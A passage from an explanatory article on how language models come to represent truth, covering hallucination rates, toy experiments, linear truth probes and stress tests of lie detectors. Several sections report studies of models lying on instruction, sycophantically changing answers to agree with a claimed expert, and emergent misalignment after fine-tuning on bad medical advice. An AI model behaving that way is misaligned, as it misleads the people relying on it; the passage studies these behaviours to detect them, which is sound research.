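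Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly at its highest setting, so GPT-6.2 Astra must miss at least 21%. If GPT-6.2 Astra gives wrong answers to 59% of the questions it misses, it answers at least 12% of all questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon can't answer more than 4% of all questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy.

Claude Fable 5.2 also has the highest net score, 67, on a scale that adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and leaves the score unchanged for refusals. If the score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, as this description suggests, the model gets about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate would then be about 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's.

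The singleton rate of a corpus cannot explain differences between two settings of the same model, such as the 4% and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. These rates can also fall quickly from one model to the next. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a drop from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Those two figures are not directly comparable with the ones in the table, because the firm updated the benchmark in October and removed questions that had become too easy.

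A low rate might simply mean that a model declines questions indiscriminately, so it is worth checking what happens to the number of correct answers. OpenAI published figures for two of its older models on SimpleQA, another test of factual recall:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |

The Artificial Analysis formula gives o4-mini a hallucination rate of 99% and gpt-5-thinking-mini a rate of 33%. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had o4-mini's knowledge and declined half the questions at random, it would have got about 12% right. It got 22%, so it would probably have answered most of the questions it declined wrongly.

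## How predicting text can produce an internal signal of truth

The third premise is that training cannot produce a distinction that the data do not identify. Pretraining rewards only accurate prediction of the next token, so it favors tracking truth only if that helps predict text. It might well help, because someone who has just written that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to write next that the Earth is flat. A model that classifies the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second, even without labels for either.

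### Writers who are usually right

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggested that models learn about truth by learning about writers. Text comes from many sources, which the paper calls agents. No agent is right about everything, but those that are usually right tend to share other features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. The paper calls the features that such a group shares its *persona*. A model that can infer the persona behind a passage will predict the rest of it better, and will thereby separate mostly true text from mostly false text. Labels from fact-checking sites could also help a model form these groups.

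An experiment with artificial arithmetic tested the idea. Each operator had two meanings, one randomly chosen as true and the other as false. For example, if an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, applying it to 3 and 2 gives a true answer of 5 and a false answer of 1. Every line of training text named an agent and gave an equation. In one corpus, agents A and B used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, while C and D used it at most 20% of the time. In the other corpus, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so no group of agents was reliable overall.

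Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on each corpus. They then trained probes to predict, before the model answered, whether its answer would be true. They trained the probes on half of the operators and tested them on the other half. The probes performed better and less erratically when the corpus contained a group of reliable agents.

In another test, an agent called G had used the true meanings of three operators but had never appeared with a fourth. When the corpus contained a reliable group, the model gave a high probability that G would use the fourth operator's true meaning. Without such a group, the model favored the false meaning, because the agent most similar to G in the training data had used the false meaning of that operator.

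The models also represented the answers they didn't give. Probes on the same activations recovered the true answer 92 to 100% of the time and the false answer 79 to 96% of the time, far more often than they recovered the answer to an unrelated operation. Joshi and colleagues infer that the model computes both answers and then selects the one that suits the agent.

Every line in the experiment named its agent, which made the task easier than real pretraining, where a model has to infer the writer from the text. The experiment also leaves label switching unresolved, because the models learned that A and B belong together but not that they are the honest ones.

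The evidence from a larger model is mixed. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Human judges found that Alpaca, an instruction-trained model, answered 32% of the test questions truthfully, and 58% after further training on true answers to other TruthfulQA questions. The questions have no facts in common, so Joshi and colleagues attribute the gain to a truthful persona. But they note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and the model may have learned to say it more. On 83 questions from another collection of misconceptions, the same training raised the share of truthful answers only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers had a clearer effect there, lowering the share to 31%.

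Probes could also predict from the question alone whether Alpaca would answer truthfully, with an accuracy of up to about 70%. Alpaca answered about 60% of the questions untruthfully, so this is only a modest improvement over always predicting an untruthful answer.

### The value of knowing whether a passage is true

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, dispensed with agents and styles altogether. Their *truth co-occurrence hypothesis* is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. To see what a model could learn from this alone, they used sequences of four tokens,

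x y x′ y′,

where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes, as in "France Paris Italy Rome". Each subject x has exactly one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, the truth rate, both attributes in a sequence are correct. Otherwise, both are random choices from the set of all attributes, A.

Whether the first pair is true then perfectly predicts whether the second will be correct or random. A model that has learned the capital of France can predict that the last token will be random if the sequence begins "France Rome" and almost certainly correct if it begins "France Paris".

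We can work out how much this is worth. Suppose a model has memorized every fact but ignores the first pair when it predicts y′. Its average loss has two parts. One is its uncertainty about whether the sequence is true. The other is the cost of guessing a random attribute when the sequence is false, which is log₂|A| bits. With a large set of attributes, the total is

H₂(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂|A|,

where H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ). A model that knows whether the sequence is true pays only the second part, so the knowledge saves it H₂(ρ) bits per sequence.

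| Truth rate, ρ | Bits saved by knowing whether the sequence is true |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.081 |
| 0.999 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0 |

The saving is largest when half of the sequences are false, and it disappears when the corpus is perfect.

Here, "true" means only that an attribute is the one that most often follows its subject. The correct attribute would still be the most frequent if only 10% of the sequences were true, because the false ones spread their attributes evenly over the whole set. This would not hold for a popular myth, since many writers repeat the same wrong answer.

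### How stored facts cancel

Ravfogel and colleagues began with a one-layer transformer, in which every token has its own coordinates, to see how a network might compute the truth of the first pair. At each position, the model holds a long list of numbers, and the layer adds the average of what it computes from the tokens so far to this list. During training, the layer developed the following pattern, simplified to two countries with every weight set to 1.

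| | Subject: France | Subject: Italy | Prediction: Paris | Prediction: Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "France" contributes | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| "Paris" contributes | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| "Rome" contributes | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum for "France Paris" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum for "France Rome" | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The model retrieves the attribute stored for the subject, and it retrieves the subject stored for the attribute with the opposite signs. Everything cancels if the subject and attribute match, and otherwise four numbers are left over.

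A linear probe can't use this difference yet. It in effect gives each token a score, adds the scores and compares the total with a cut-off. But "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" together contain the same four tokens as "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". The two true pairs therefore have the same combined score as the two false pairs, so no cut-off can separate the true pairs from the false ones.

The next step, normalization, solves this problem by dividing the list by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. At the second token, the list contains a 1 for the current token and a 1 for its position, plus any leftovers. A true pair has no leftovers, so its list has length √2. A false pair has four, each of size ½ because the layer averages over two tokens, so its list has length √(2 + 4 × ¼) = √3. After the division, the entry for position is about 0.71 for every true pair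 and 0.58 for every false pair. A cut-off between those values separates true pairs from false ones, whatever the subject.

The same division changes the model's prediction of y′. After a true pair, the length is smaller, so dividing by it leaves larger numbers and the model gives the stored attribute a higher probability. After a false pair, the probabilities are flatter, and the model gives the correct attributes of the two subjects equal probability. This saves some of the H₂(ρ) bits.

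### Training with few falsehoods and with none

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the parameters of a one-layer model, including those that control attention, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and a truth rate of 0.99. Within about 1,000 batches, the model had memorized the facts and gave the correct attribute a probability near 1 in false sequences as well as true ones. A probe could separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, and the change was abrupt. At about the same time, the model became less confident after a false first pair. By then it had processed about a million sequences, of which roughly 10,000 were false.

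Memorization presumably comes first because a model can't detect that "France Rome" is a mismatch until it has stored the capital of France. The second stage took longer when falsehoods were rarer, but it still occurred at a truth rate of 0.999, where knowing whether a sequence is true saves only about a hundredth of a bit.

At a truth rate of 1, the separation never appeared in the fully trained model, but it did appear in the simpler model, whose attention was fixed so that every position gave equal weight to all the tokens so far. When every sequence is true, the first pair doesn't help predict y′. A model that can adjust its attention therefore learns to attend only to x′, and information about the first pair never reaches the place where a probe could use it. A model with fixed attention can't exclude the first pair, and the canceling pattern seems to keep it from interfering with the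 prediction.

The fixed-attention result is not a counterexample to the third premise, even though a model trained only on true pairs separates them from false ones. The model is right only because each subject has exactly one correct attribute. If some subjects had a second correct attribute that the corpus never mentioned, the same corpus would produce the same model, which would treat the second attribute as false, as in the argument from two worlds. The model's built-in bias happened to suit the world in which the researchers tested it, and that advantage disappeared when its attention was learned instead of fixed.

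The result at 0.999 is more useful to someone who wants models to learn about truth. One unlabeled false sequence in a thousand was enough for the model to represent truth. These false sequences play the same role as the unlabeled negatives in PU learning. Without them in the corpus, training would not reward the model for representing truth.

The toy model is therefore consistent with the third premise, since training found a distinction that the data identified through the link between the first pair and the second. It casts doubt on the second premise, because no sequence carried a label.

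### Tests on sentences and larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues took a first step toward real language with CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements, such as where someone was born or which language they speak. They made a false version of each statement by swapping in another answer of the same type. They then joined the statements in pairs, either both true or both false, with a truth rate of 0.99, and trained transformers of up to nine layers on them. The models again memorized the facts first and separated true from false later. By the end of training, the separation in the final layer was nearly perfect.

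Each of these models saw only one type of fact, so the experiment could not show whether a distinction learned from birthplaces would carry over to languages, as a general signal of truth would have to. Real facts also constrain one another in ways that the pairs do not. If place A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C, so a false statement about any of them may conflict with several true ones.

Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model from Meta, behaved as the hypothesis predicts. It gave the correct ending of a sentence a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. The researchers also computed the average activations for true and for false statements and added three times the difference to the model's activations in one layer. This tended to raise the probability of the correct ending, even after false sentences. But all the sentences were about which language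 someone speaks, so the model may have detected only that the list gave the wrong languages, which would not require a broader notion of falsehood.

Ravfogel and colleagues also examined copies of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, saved at different points in its pretraining. They gave each copy statements that followed either true or false ones, and trained probes to detect whether the earlier statements were true or false.

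| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The two stages overlap here. The probe improved while the model was still learning facts, perhaps because a real corpus keeps supplying new ones. In Pythia, the separation builds up gradually over many layers, and the researchers found no evidence that normalization creates it. The toy model thus shows one way that predicting text can produce a truth signal, but large models probably develop one in other ways too. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) suggests that probes on early layers may pick up surface features, such as whether a sentence contains a negation, rather than truth.

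### Whether falsehoods cluster in real text

In the toy data, one false statement guarantees that the next will be random. To test whether real text has a similar pattern, Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of documents in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. They kept the 71,274 events with a definite verdict, of which 2.09% were "certain-false". If the certain-false events were scattered at random, the probability that two events from the same document were both certain-false would be 0.00044. The actual probability was 0.0009, about twice as high.

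Even at face value, this link is weak. If one event in a document is certain-false, the chance that another is too rises from about 2% to about 4%. Under the toy model's assumptions, knowing whether one earlier event is certain-false would save about 0.0003 bits, while a perfect link at the same rate of falsehood would save about 0.15 bits, or 500 times as much. A model that has read many earlier statements could save more, and a model did learn a signal that saved a hundredth of a bit. But nobody has shown that a model would learn a signal as weak as this one.

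The bigger problem is that the annotators marked whether events happened, not whether sentences were true. In *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), the label that Ravfogel and colleagues count as certain-false means that an event certainly did not happen or will not happen. In one example, a driver braked but "was unable to stop" in time. The event "stop" gets this label, though the sentence itself may be true. Li and colleagues also told annotators to judge only from the text, so a false report of a real-sounding event would count as certain-true.

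The figures, then, describe how often documents report that something did not happen. Such reports would cluster even if every document were accurate. For instance, an article about a canceled concert tour may mention several concerts that never took place. One annotation rule may add to this clustering. When annotators label an event as not having happened, they must give the same label to events that the document treats as its preconditions.

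The documents are also an odd place to look for falsehoods. They are the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about events, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) explain in *MAVEN*, although Ravfogel and colleagues call them news articles. A better test would take claims that fact-checkers have rated, from sources of very different quality, and see whether the false ones come from the same documents. The hypothesis is plausible for conspiracy websites and tabloids, but less so for honest mistakes, such as a wrong date in an otherwise careful biography.

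### How many statements from one source are enough

If falsehoods cluster by source, the data are a mixture of statements from two kinds of source. Statistical work on mixtures shows that when each source contributes only one statement, we can't identify the two kinds without labels or further assumptions, because many different pairs of components add up to the same mixture. It helps to have several statements that we know came from the same source, even if we don't know which kind of source it is.

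Imagine that we can observe only whether each claim in a document agrees with the most common answer in the corpus. Here are two explanations of the same collection:

| | Half of writers agree 90% of the time, half agree 50% | 80% of writers agree 80% of the time, 20% agree 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One claim agrees | 70% | 70% |
| Two claims from one writer both agree | 53% | 53% |
| Three claims from one writer all agree | 42.7% | 41.5% |

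With one or two claims per document, the explanations predict exactly the same data. The third claim tells them apart.

Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) proved in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* the general rule that a mixture of m components is identifiable if each group contains 2m − 1 samples from the same component, whatever the components look like. With two kinds of writer, three claims from each writer are enough. Some mixtures remain ambiguous with only 2m − 2 samples per group.

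"Identifiable" has a slightly weaker meaning here than elsewhere, because it rules out only alternatives with the same number of components or fewer. Vandermeulen and Scott (2016) showed in *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models* that also ruling out mixtures with more components takes 2m samples.

Real text has more than two kinds of writer. With ten kinds, the rule requires 19 claims from each writer, though fewer are enough if the kinds are sufficiently different. Three are enough if the mixture's components, one for each kind of writer, are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022) covers the cases in between. If every set of k of the m components is linearly independent, the mixture is identifiable from (2m − 1)/(k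 − 1) samples per group, rounded up. For ten kinds of writer, any four of which are independent, that is seven claims per writer.

Two samples are enough under a stronger condition called joint irreducibility, which is similar to the irreducibility assumption in PU learning. It holds, for example, if each kind of writer makes some claims that no other kind ever makes. The toy sequences contain only two pairs, and they nearly meet this condition, except that a random attribute is occasionally the correct one (1 time in 512 in the main experiment).

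These theorems show how unlabeled text could identify a distinction that isolated statements could not. But they make the demanding assumption that all the samples in a group are independent draws from one component. A single article can be reliable about history and wrong about medicine, and its later claims often follow from its earlier ones.

The theorems also don't imply that the components will differ in truthfulness. Vandermeulen and Scott's example is topic modeling, where the groups are documents, the samples are words and the components are topics. Documents differ in subject, style, date and political outlook, and any of these could separate them more clearly than accuracy does. Even if accuracy were the only difference, label switching would remain, so a learner would need other information to determine which writers are truthful.

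### Errors that follow a rule

That extra help could come from a built-in preference for simpler or more regular patterns. True answers to arithmetic problems follow a rule, while mistakes may have no consistent pattern, so a model might favor the truth because it is easier to learn. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training transformers on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

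Comparing the correct answer with a single wrong one would be misleading. Suppose that a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 among ten possible errors. The correct answer beats each error easily, but the model has only reproduced the frequencies in its training data. Krestnikov therefore measured the correct answer's share of the probability,

P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(error) over all possible errors),

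which is 50% for a model that merely copies those frequencies.

When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct answer a share of 59.0%. A conventional comparison with one error at a time gave an accuracy of 87.4%, which greatly exaggerates the model's preference for the correct answer. When a single false rule generated every error of a given type, the share was 48.8%, slightly below half because the false solutions were slightly shorter. Models of up to 3 billion parameters gave similar results, with shares of 54 to 57% against random errors and 49 to 51% against a consistent false rule.

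The one exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. The correct answer's share was 55.6%, higher than the false rule's, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. The results also did not support the original idea that models give a larger share to answers that take less information to describe, because making a false rule more complicated did not increase the correct answer's share once all the possible errors were counted.

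It did matter whether the model could predict the error. In another experiment, Krestnikov let one digit of the problem determine which error appeared, a pattern that a model can learn. The correct answer's share fell to between 43 and 45%, although the models tested most closely still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the error that fit the pattern.

The consistent false rule resembles the two worlds behind the third premise. Both sets of answers are regular and equally common, so the model has no basis for preferring the true one. If one set is more common, the model favors it. When the false rule supplied 60% of the training examples, models preferred its answer in 72% of comparisons. When it supplied 80%, they preferred its answer in 90%. Medical myths that many websites repeat in the same form are more like this false rule than like random errors.

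## What probes trained on labeled statements show

Ravfogel's toy models show one way predicting text can produce an internal signal of truth. To look for such a signal in large models, researchers usually train a probe on statements they have labeled true or false. These probes can be almost perfectly accurate on statements like those in their training set, but they sometimes do worse than guessing on other kinds of statements. Even where they succeed, they may be detecting something that merely correlates with truth.

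### Building a probe

For simple statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan", researchers usually record the activations in one layer at the last token, because the activations there can depend on the whole statement. Each statement then has a list of numbers, h, and a label. *Logistic regression* finds the weights w and the constant b for which

Pr(true | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

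fits the labels best. The weights define the truth direction. A simpler method, the *difference of means*, takes the average activations of the true statements, subtracts the average activations of the false ones, and uses the result as the direction.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which depend on a statement's topic as well as its truth:

| Statement | Activations | First activation | First minus second |
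|---|---|---|---|
| True, about a city | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| False, about a city | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| True, about a chemical element | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| False, about a chemical element | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0), which points along the first activation. With a cut-off at zero, a score along this direction misclassifies the false city statement and the true element statement. Logistic regression learns to subtract the second activation from the first, which cancels the effect of topic and classifies all four statements correctly.

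But the direction that best separates true statements from false ones is a poor estimate of how truth changes the activations. Replacing a false statement with a true one on the same topic raises the first activation by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. The difference between the mean activations of true and false statements equals this change exactly.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found the same thing in Llama-2 models. They asked a model to label Spanish translations TRUE or FALSE, and shifted its activations along directions that probes had learned from statements about cities. They scored each direction on a scale where 0 means the shift had no effect and 1 means the model labeled incorrect translations TRUE as confidently as it did correct ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from the difference of means scored 0.85 and the one from logistic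 regression scored 0.33, although the two probes classified translations about equally well.

These results suggest that the model uses the direction, but a comparison with a probe for probable text weakens the case. Marks and Tegmark trained this probe to tell probable from improbable final words in text that made no factual claims. Its difference of means scored 0.70 in the same experiment, although it was bad at classifying true and false statements in general. They suggest that it reached this score because true translations are nearly always more probable than false ones.

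Researchers supply the labels whichever method they use, so a probe's success doesn't show that pretraining marked one side as true. If they swapped all the labels, the probe would be just as accurate, with its direction reversed.

A probe's accuracy on its training statements shows little. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* used probes with 4,096 weights and trained some on 1,116 statements. With more weights than examples, a linear probe can nearly always fit its training labels perfectly, even if they are random. Testing a probe therefore requires new statements, preferably of kinds that were not in the training set.

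### The word "not"

In an early study, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks on activations from Meta's OPT-6.7B, using 6,084 statements on six topics. They trained each network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, with good results. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the method on a larger Llama model and inserted "not" into some of the test statements. Accuracy on scientific facts fell from 81–83% to 37–41%.

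A probe whose outputs were unaffected by "not" would have got about 18% right, so the word did affect these probes slightly. Accuracy on negated scientific facts rose only slightly, to 53–60%, when the training set included all the original statements and 550 negated statements about companies.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may represent both truth and something like close association. "Paris" and "France" go together whether or not the sentence contains "not". Among ordinary statements, the true ones pair closely associated names, while among negated statements the false ones do. Bürger and colleagues (2024) separated the two effects in a way that we can write as

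activations = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

where μ is an average, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for ordinary statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose meaning flips with "not".

The gap between true and false is 2(t_G + t_P) for ordinary statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. If t_P is much longer than t_G, these gaps point in nearly opposite directions, and a probe trained on ordinary statements reverses the labels of negated ones. If t_G is much longer, the gaps are nearly the same, and the probe works on both. If t_G and t_P are equally long and at right angles, the gaps are too, and the probe does no better than chance on negated statements.

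*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found this progression within a single model, the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on ordinary statements about cities were almost perfect on new ones from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10. At layer 12, t_G and t_P explained similar shares of the truth-related variation. In the middle layers, t_G then explained the larger share, and the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

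An AUROC near 0 means the probe ranks the negated statements almost perfectly backwards, whereas 0.5 would mean it does no better than chance. The early layers therefore contain the information needed to sort these statements, since reversing the probe would make it almost perfect. But someone without labeled negated examples wouldn't know to reverse it.

### Moving a probe to other kinds of statement

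Probes on the middle layers also have limits. The same study tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which the model can check as two separate facts. Probes for simple facts worked on these, but not on lists of five cities, where the model has to count. A probe trained on the two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city lists. One trained on five-city lists reached 0.82, so the information was present, but along a different direction.

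Some probes transferred surprisingly well. At layer 25, probes trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities, which share almost nothing with sums except that they can be true or false.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested Llama-3.3-70B on a wider range of material. They collected true and false statements of four types (definitions, empirical facts, logic and facts about fictional worlds), along with descriptions of ethical and unethical behavior. They also built two sets of lies. In one, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, a true or false statement followed the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world".

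Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain, and the probes for the five basic types worked well on one another's domains. They mostly failed on the two sets of lies. A probe trained on one of those sets, "dishonest person", had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on the basic types.

The labels explain part of that low score. In the "dishonest person" set, a true statement counts as a lie because it violates the prompt's instructions. A probe that learned only truth from these examples would learn it backwards and score close to 0 on ordinary facts. The actual score suggests the probe learned a mixture of reversed truth and something else.

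A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each one, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence of a general truth direction. But to do well on the "dishonest person" set, the probe must rank false statements above true ones, so it can't be tracking factual truth alone. It may be tracking something closer to whether a statement is honest in its context.

The direction that worked in every domain was also of little use for changing the model's behavior. Pushing activations along it slightly reduced the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while pushing them along the directions for single domains increased that relative confidence.

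Ying and colleagues also found that the angle between two truth directions can be a misleading measure of how similarly the probes behave. For example, two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8, so they point in largely opposite directions. But if the first activation has a standard deviation of 10 and the second has one of 0.1, both scores depend almost entirely on the first activation, and the probes give nearly identical rankings. Weighting each dimension by how much its activations vary raises the similarity to 0.998. In Llama-3.3-70B, this weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

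So a right angle between two truth directions is weak evidence that a model has two notions of truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports a right angle between the directions for simple facts with and without the question "Is the following correct?" before them. The probes for simple facts also lost much of their accuracy in some layers when the question was added, which is better evidence of a difference.

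Training after pretraining also affects how well probes work. Probes trained on four of the basic types detected the answers that flattered the user with an AUROC of 0.74 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama base model, but only 0.62 in its chat version. The later training made the model's representation of this kind of lie less similar to that of ordinary falsehood.

### What the wording gives away

A probe may also succeed because the statements' wording reveals the labels. Garg's wording-only classifiers measure this by predicting the labels from short runs of letters and words in each statement. Such a classifier's accuracy is a *floor*, and only the part of a probe's score above it can be evidence about the model.

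For statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", the floor was 97 to 99%. A classifier can add points for a large number before "is" and subtract points for a large number after "than", so a probe's accuracy on these statements shows very little. These cues don't help with Spanish vocabulary. When Garg trained on number comparisons and tested on translations, the floor was 49%, while Marks and Tegmark's probes reached 97%. The probes therefore covered (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the distance between the floor and a perfect score.

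Template statements are very different from the model's own mistakes, which are the ones users care about. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three small models' answers to trivia questions. An ordinary probe for this task can pick up on irrelevant differences, such as length if correct answers tend to be shorter.

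To prevent this, they added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was appropriate. Half of the correct answers got "True" and half got "False", and likewise for the wrong answers, so a probe that looks only at the answer, or only at the added word, is right half the time.

They tested the probes on two other collections of questions, HaluEval and PopQA, without retraining. The AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects. The results for Llama-3.2-3B show the benefit and the cost of the method:

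| Test questions | Ordinary correct/wrong probe | Probe with added "True" or "False" |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (same source as the training questions) | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| HaluEval | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| PopQA | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The ordinary probe did better on material like its training set, but the new method did better in five of the six tests on other collections. We would expect this if the ordinary probe had learned some patterns specific to its training set. However, the two probes also read different tokens, so the labels may not account for all of the new method's advantage.

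The balancing doesn't remove every shortcut. Suppose 80% of short answers are correct and 80% of long ones are wrong. A rule that accepts "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones will be right 80% of the time without any information about truth. Combining length and the added word in this way takes a nonlinear rule, and the best probes here were small neural networks, which can learn one. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out.

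The scores are low partly because the task is hard. If a model never learned a fact, its activations can't contain the answer, and a probe can at best detect that the model is guessing. Some labels were also questionable. On PopQA, the models often replied with a clarifying question, which the scoring counted as a wrong answer.

### What the signal might be

A probe that beats the wording floor has found something in the model's activations that goes with truth. That could be truth itself. It could also be agreement with what text usually says, the likelihood of the words, or the stance of whoever is speaking. Three false statements would be enough to tell all four apart:

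| False statement | Truth | Usual text | Likelihood | Speaker's stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular myth, with no speaker given | low | high | high | none |
| A wrong sum, after examples that reward wrong sums | low | low | high | low |
| "The Earth is flat", in the voice of a flat-earther | low | low | high | high |

Each column gives the score that we would expect if the probe tracked that property. Any two columns differ in at least one row.

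The easiest alternative explanation to rule out is that truth probes detect likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though "France" makes the statement false. Across Marks and Tegmark's negated statements, truth correlated with log probability at −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations. Their probes trained to detect probable text did worse than chance on data like these, while the better truth probes still separated true statements from false ones.

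von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built tests in which truth conflicts with a rival property:

- **Likelihood:** the prompt contains wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so another wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one.
- **Persona's belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately believes, for instance, that 7 × 6 = 13, but who may or may not say so.
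- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]".
- **Role-play:** the prompt tells the model to be someone such as a flat-earther, and the probe has to rank a correct answer above the one that the character would give.

They applied eight existing probes and one of their own to Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the AUROC of three probes trained on simple factual statements. The last one was also trained on examples in which the model is instructed to answer incorrectly.

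| Test | Plain statements | Statements in chat format | Chat format plus orders to answer incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.982 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Persona's belief | 0.621 | 0.791 | 1.000 |
| Compliance | 0.070 | 0.105 | 1.000 |
| Role-play | 0.607 | 0.885 | 0.976 |

The first two probes passed the likelihood test but reversed almost all the labels on the compliance test. In most training data, a false statement also violates what the model should do, so a probe can easily detect noncompliance instead of falsehood. The added examples separate the two because the model complies by giving the false answer.

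Von Klinski and colleagues designed the new probe's training data to remove the problems that the first three tests check for, so its perfect scores on those tests are unsurprising. Its score in role-play is better evidence, but other confusions probably remain. With Gemma 4, a Google model, one of the older probes was almost perfect on the first three tests but had an AUROC of 0.171 in role-play.

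In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) compared falsehoods that a character would have believed with falsehoods on similar topics that the character would have rejected, to separate truth from the speaker's stance more directly. For Charles Darwin, the first kind included "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", which people of his time accepted. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each of 15 personas. The resulting models answered as the character 98% of the time when asked about identity, such as name and birthplace. But falsehoods that the character would have believed moved only 5% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one.

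Stance still had some effect. Role-play lowered scores more for falsehoods that the character would have rejected than for those the character would have accepted. Training on bad medical advice had a much larger effect. It can make models harmful in unrelated ways, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In these models, false statements that denied or defended historical atrocities moved 28% of the way toward true.

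The text before a statement can matter even without role-play. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that truth directions are sensitive to context, and warns that a probe may pick up truth as judged from another perspective. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared the activations for true and false answers with and without a passage. Passages rotated the truth direction more when they contradicted what the model had learned than when they agreed with it.

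Truth is much harder to separate from agreement with what text usually says. Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial statements and acknowledge that they can't distinguish being true from being "commonly believed". Von Klinski and colleagues dropped every role-play question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so their tests don't help, because the truth never conflicts with the model's usual answer.

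An experiment in *Social Priors* (2026) suggests that the claims a truth direction marks as true can depend on the model's training text. The researchers fitted a direction on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and Spanish words, and applied it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned copies. It still ranked ordinary true statements above false ones, with a median AUROC of 0.96. The researchers also tested claims about four alternative "worlds". Negating these claims lowered scores for the world a copy had learned and raised them for the three it rejected, in all 12 cases they could test.

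We would expect this given the argument from two worlds. If a falsehood appears in the corpus exactly as a fact would, labels for other statements won't help a probe identify it as false.

### Facts that a model holds but does not state

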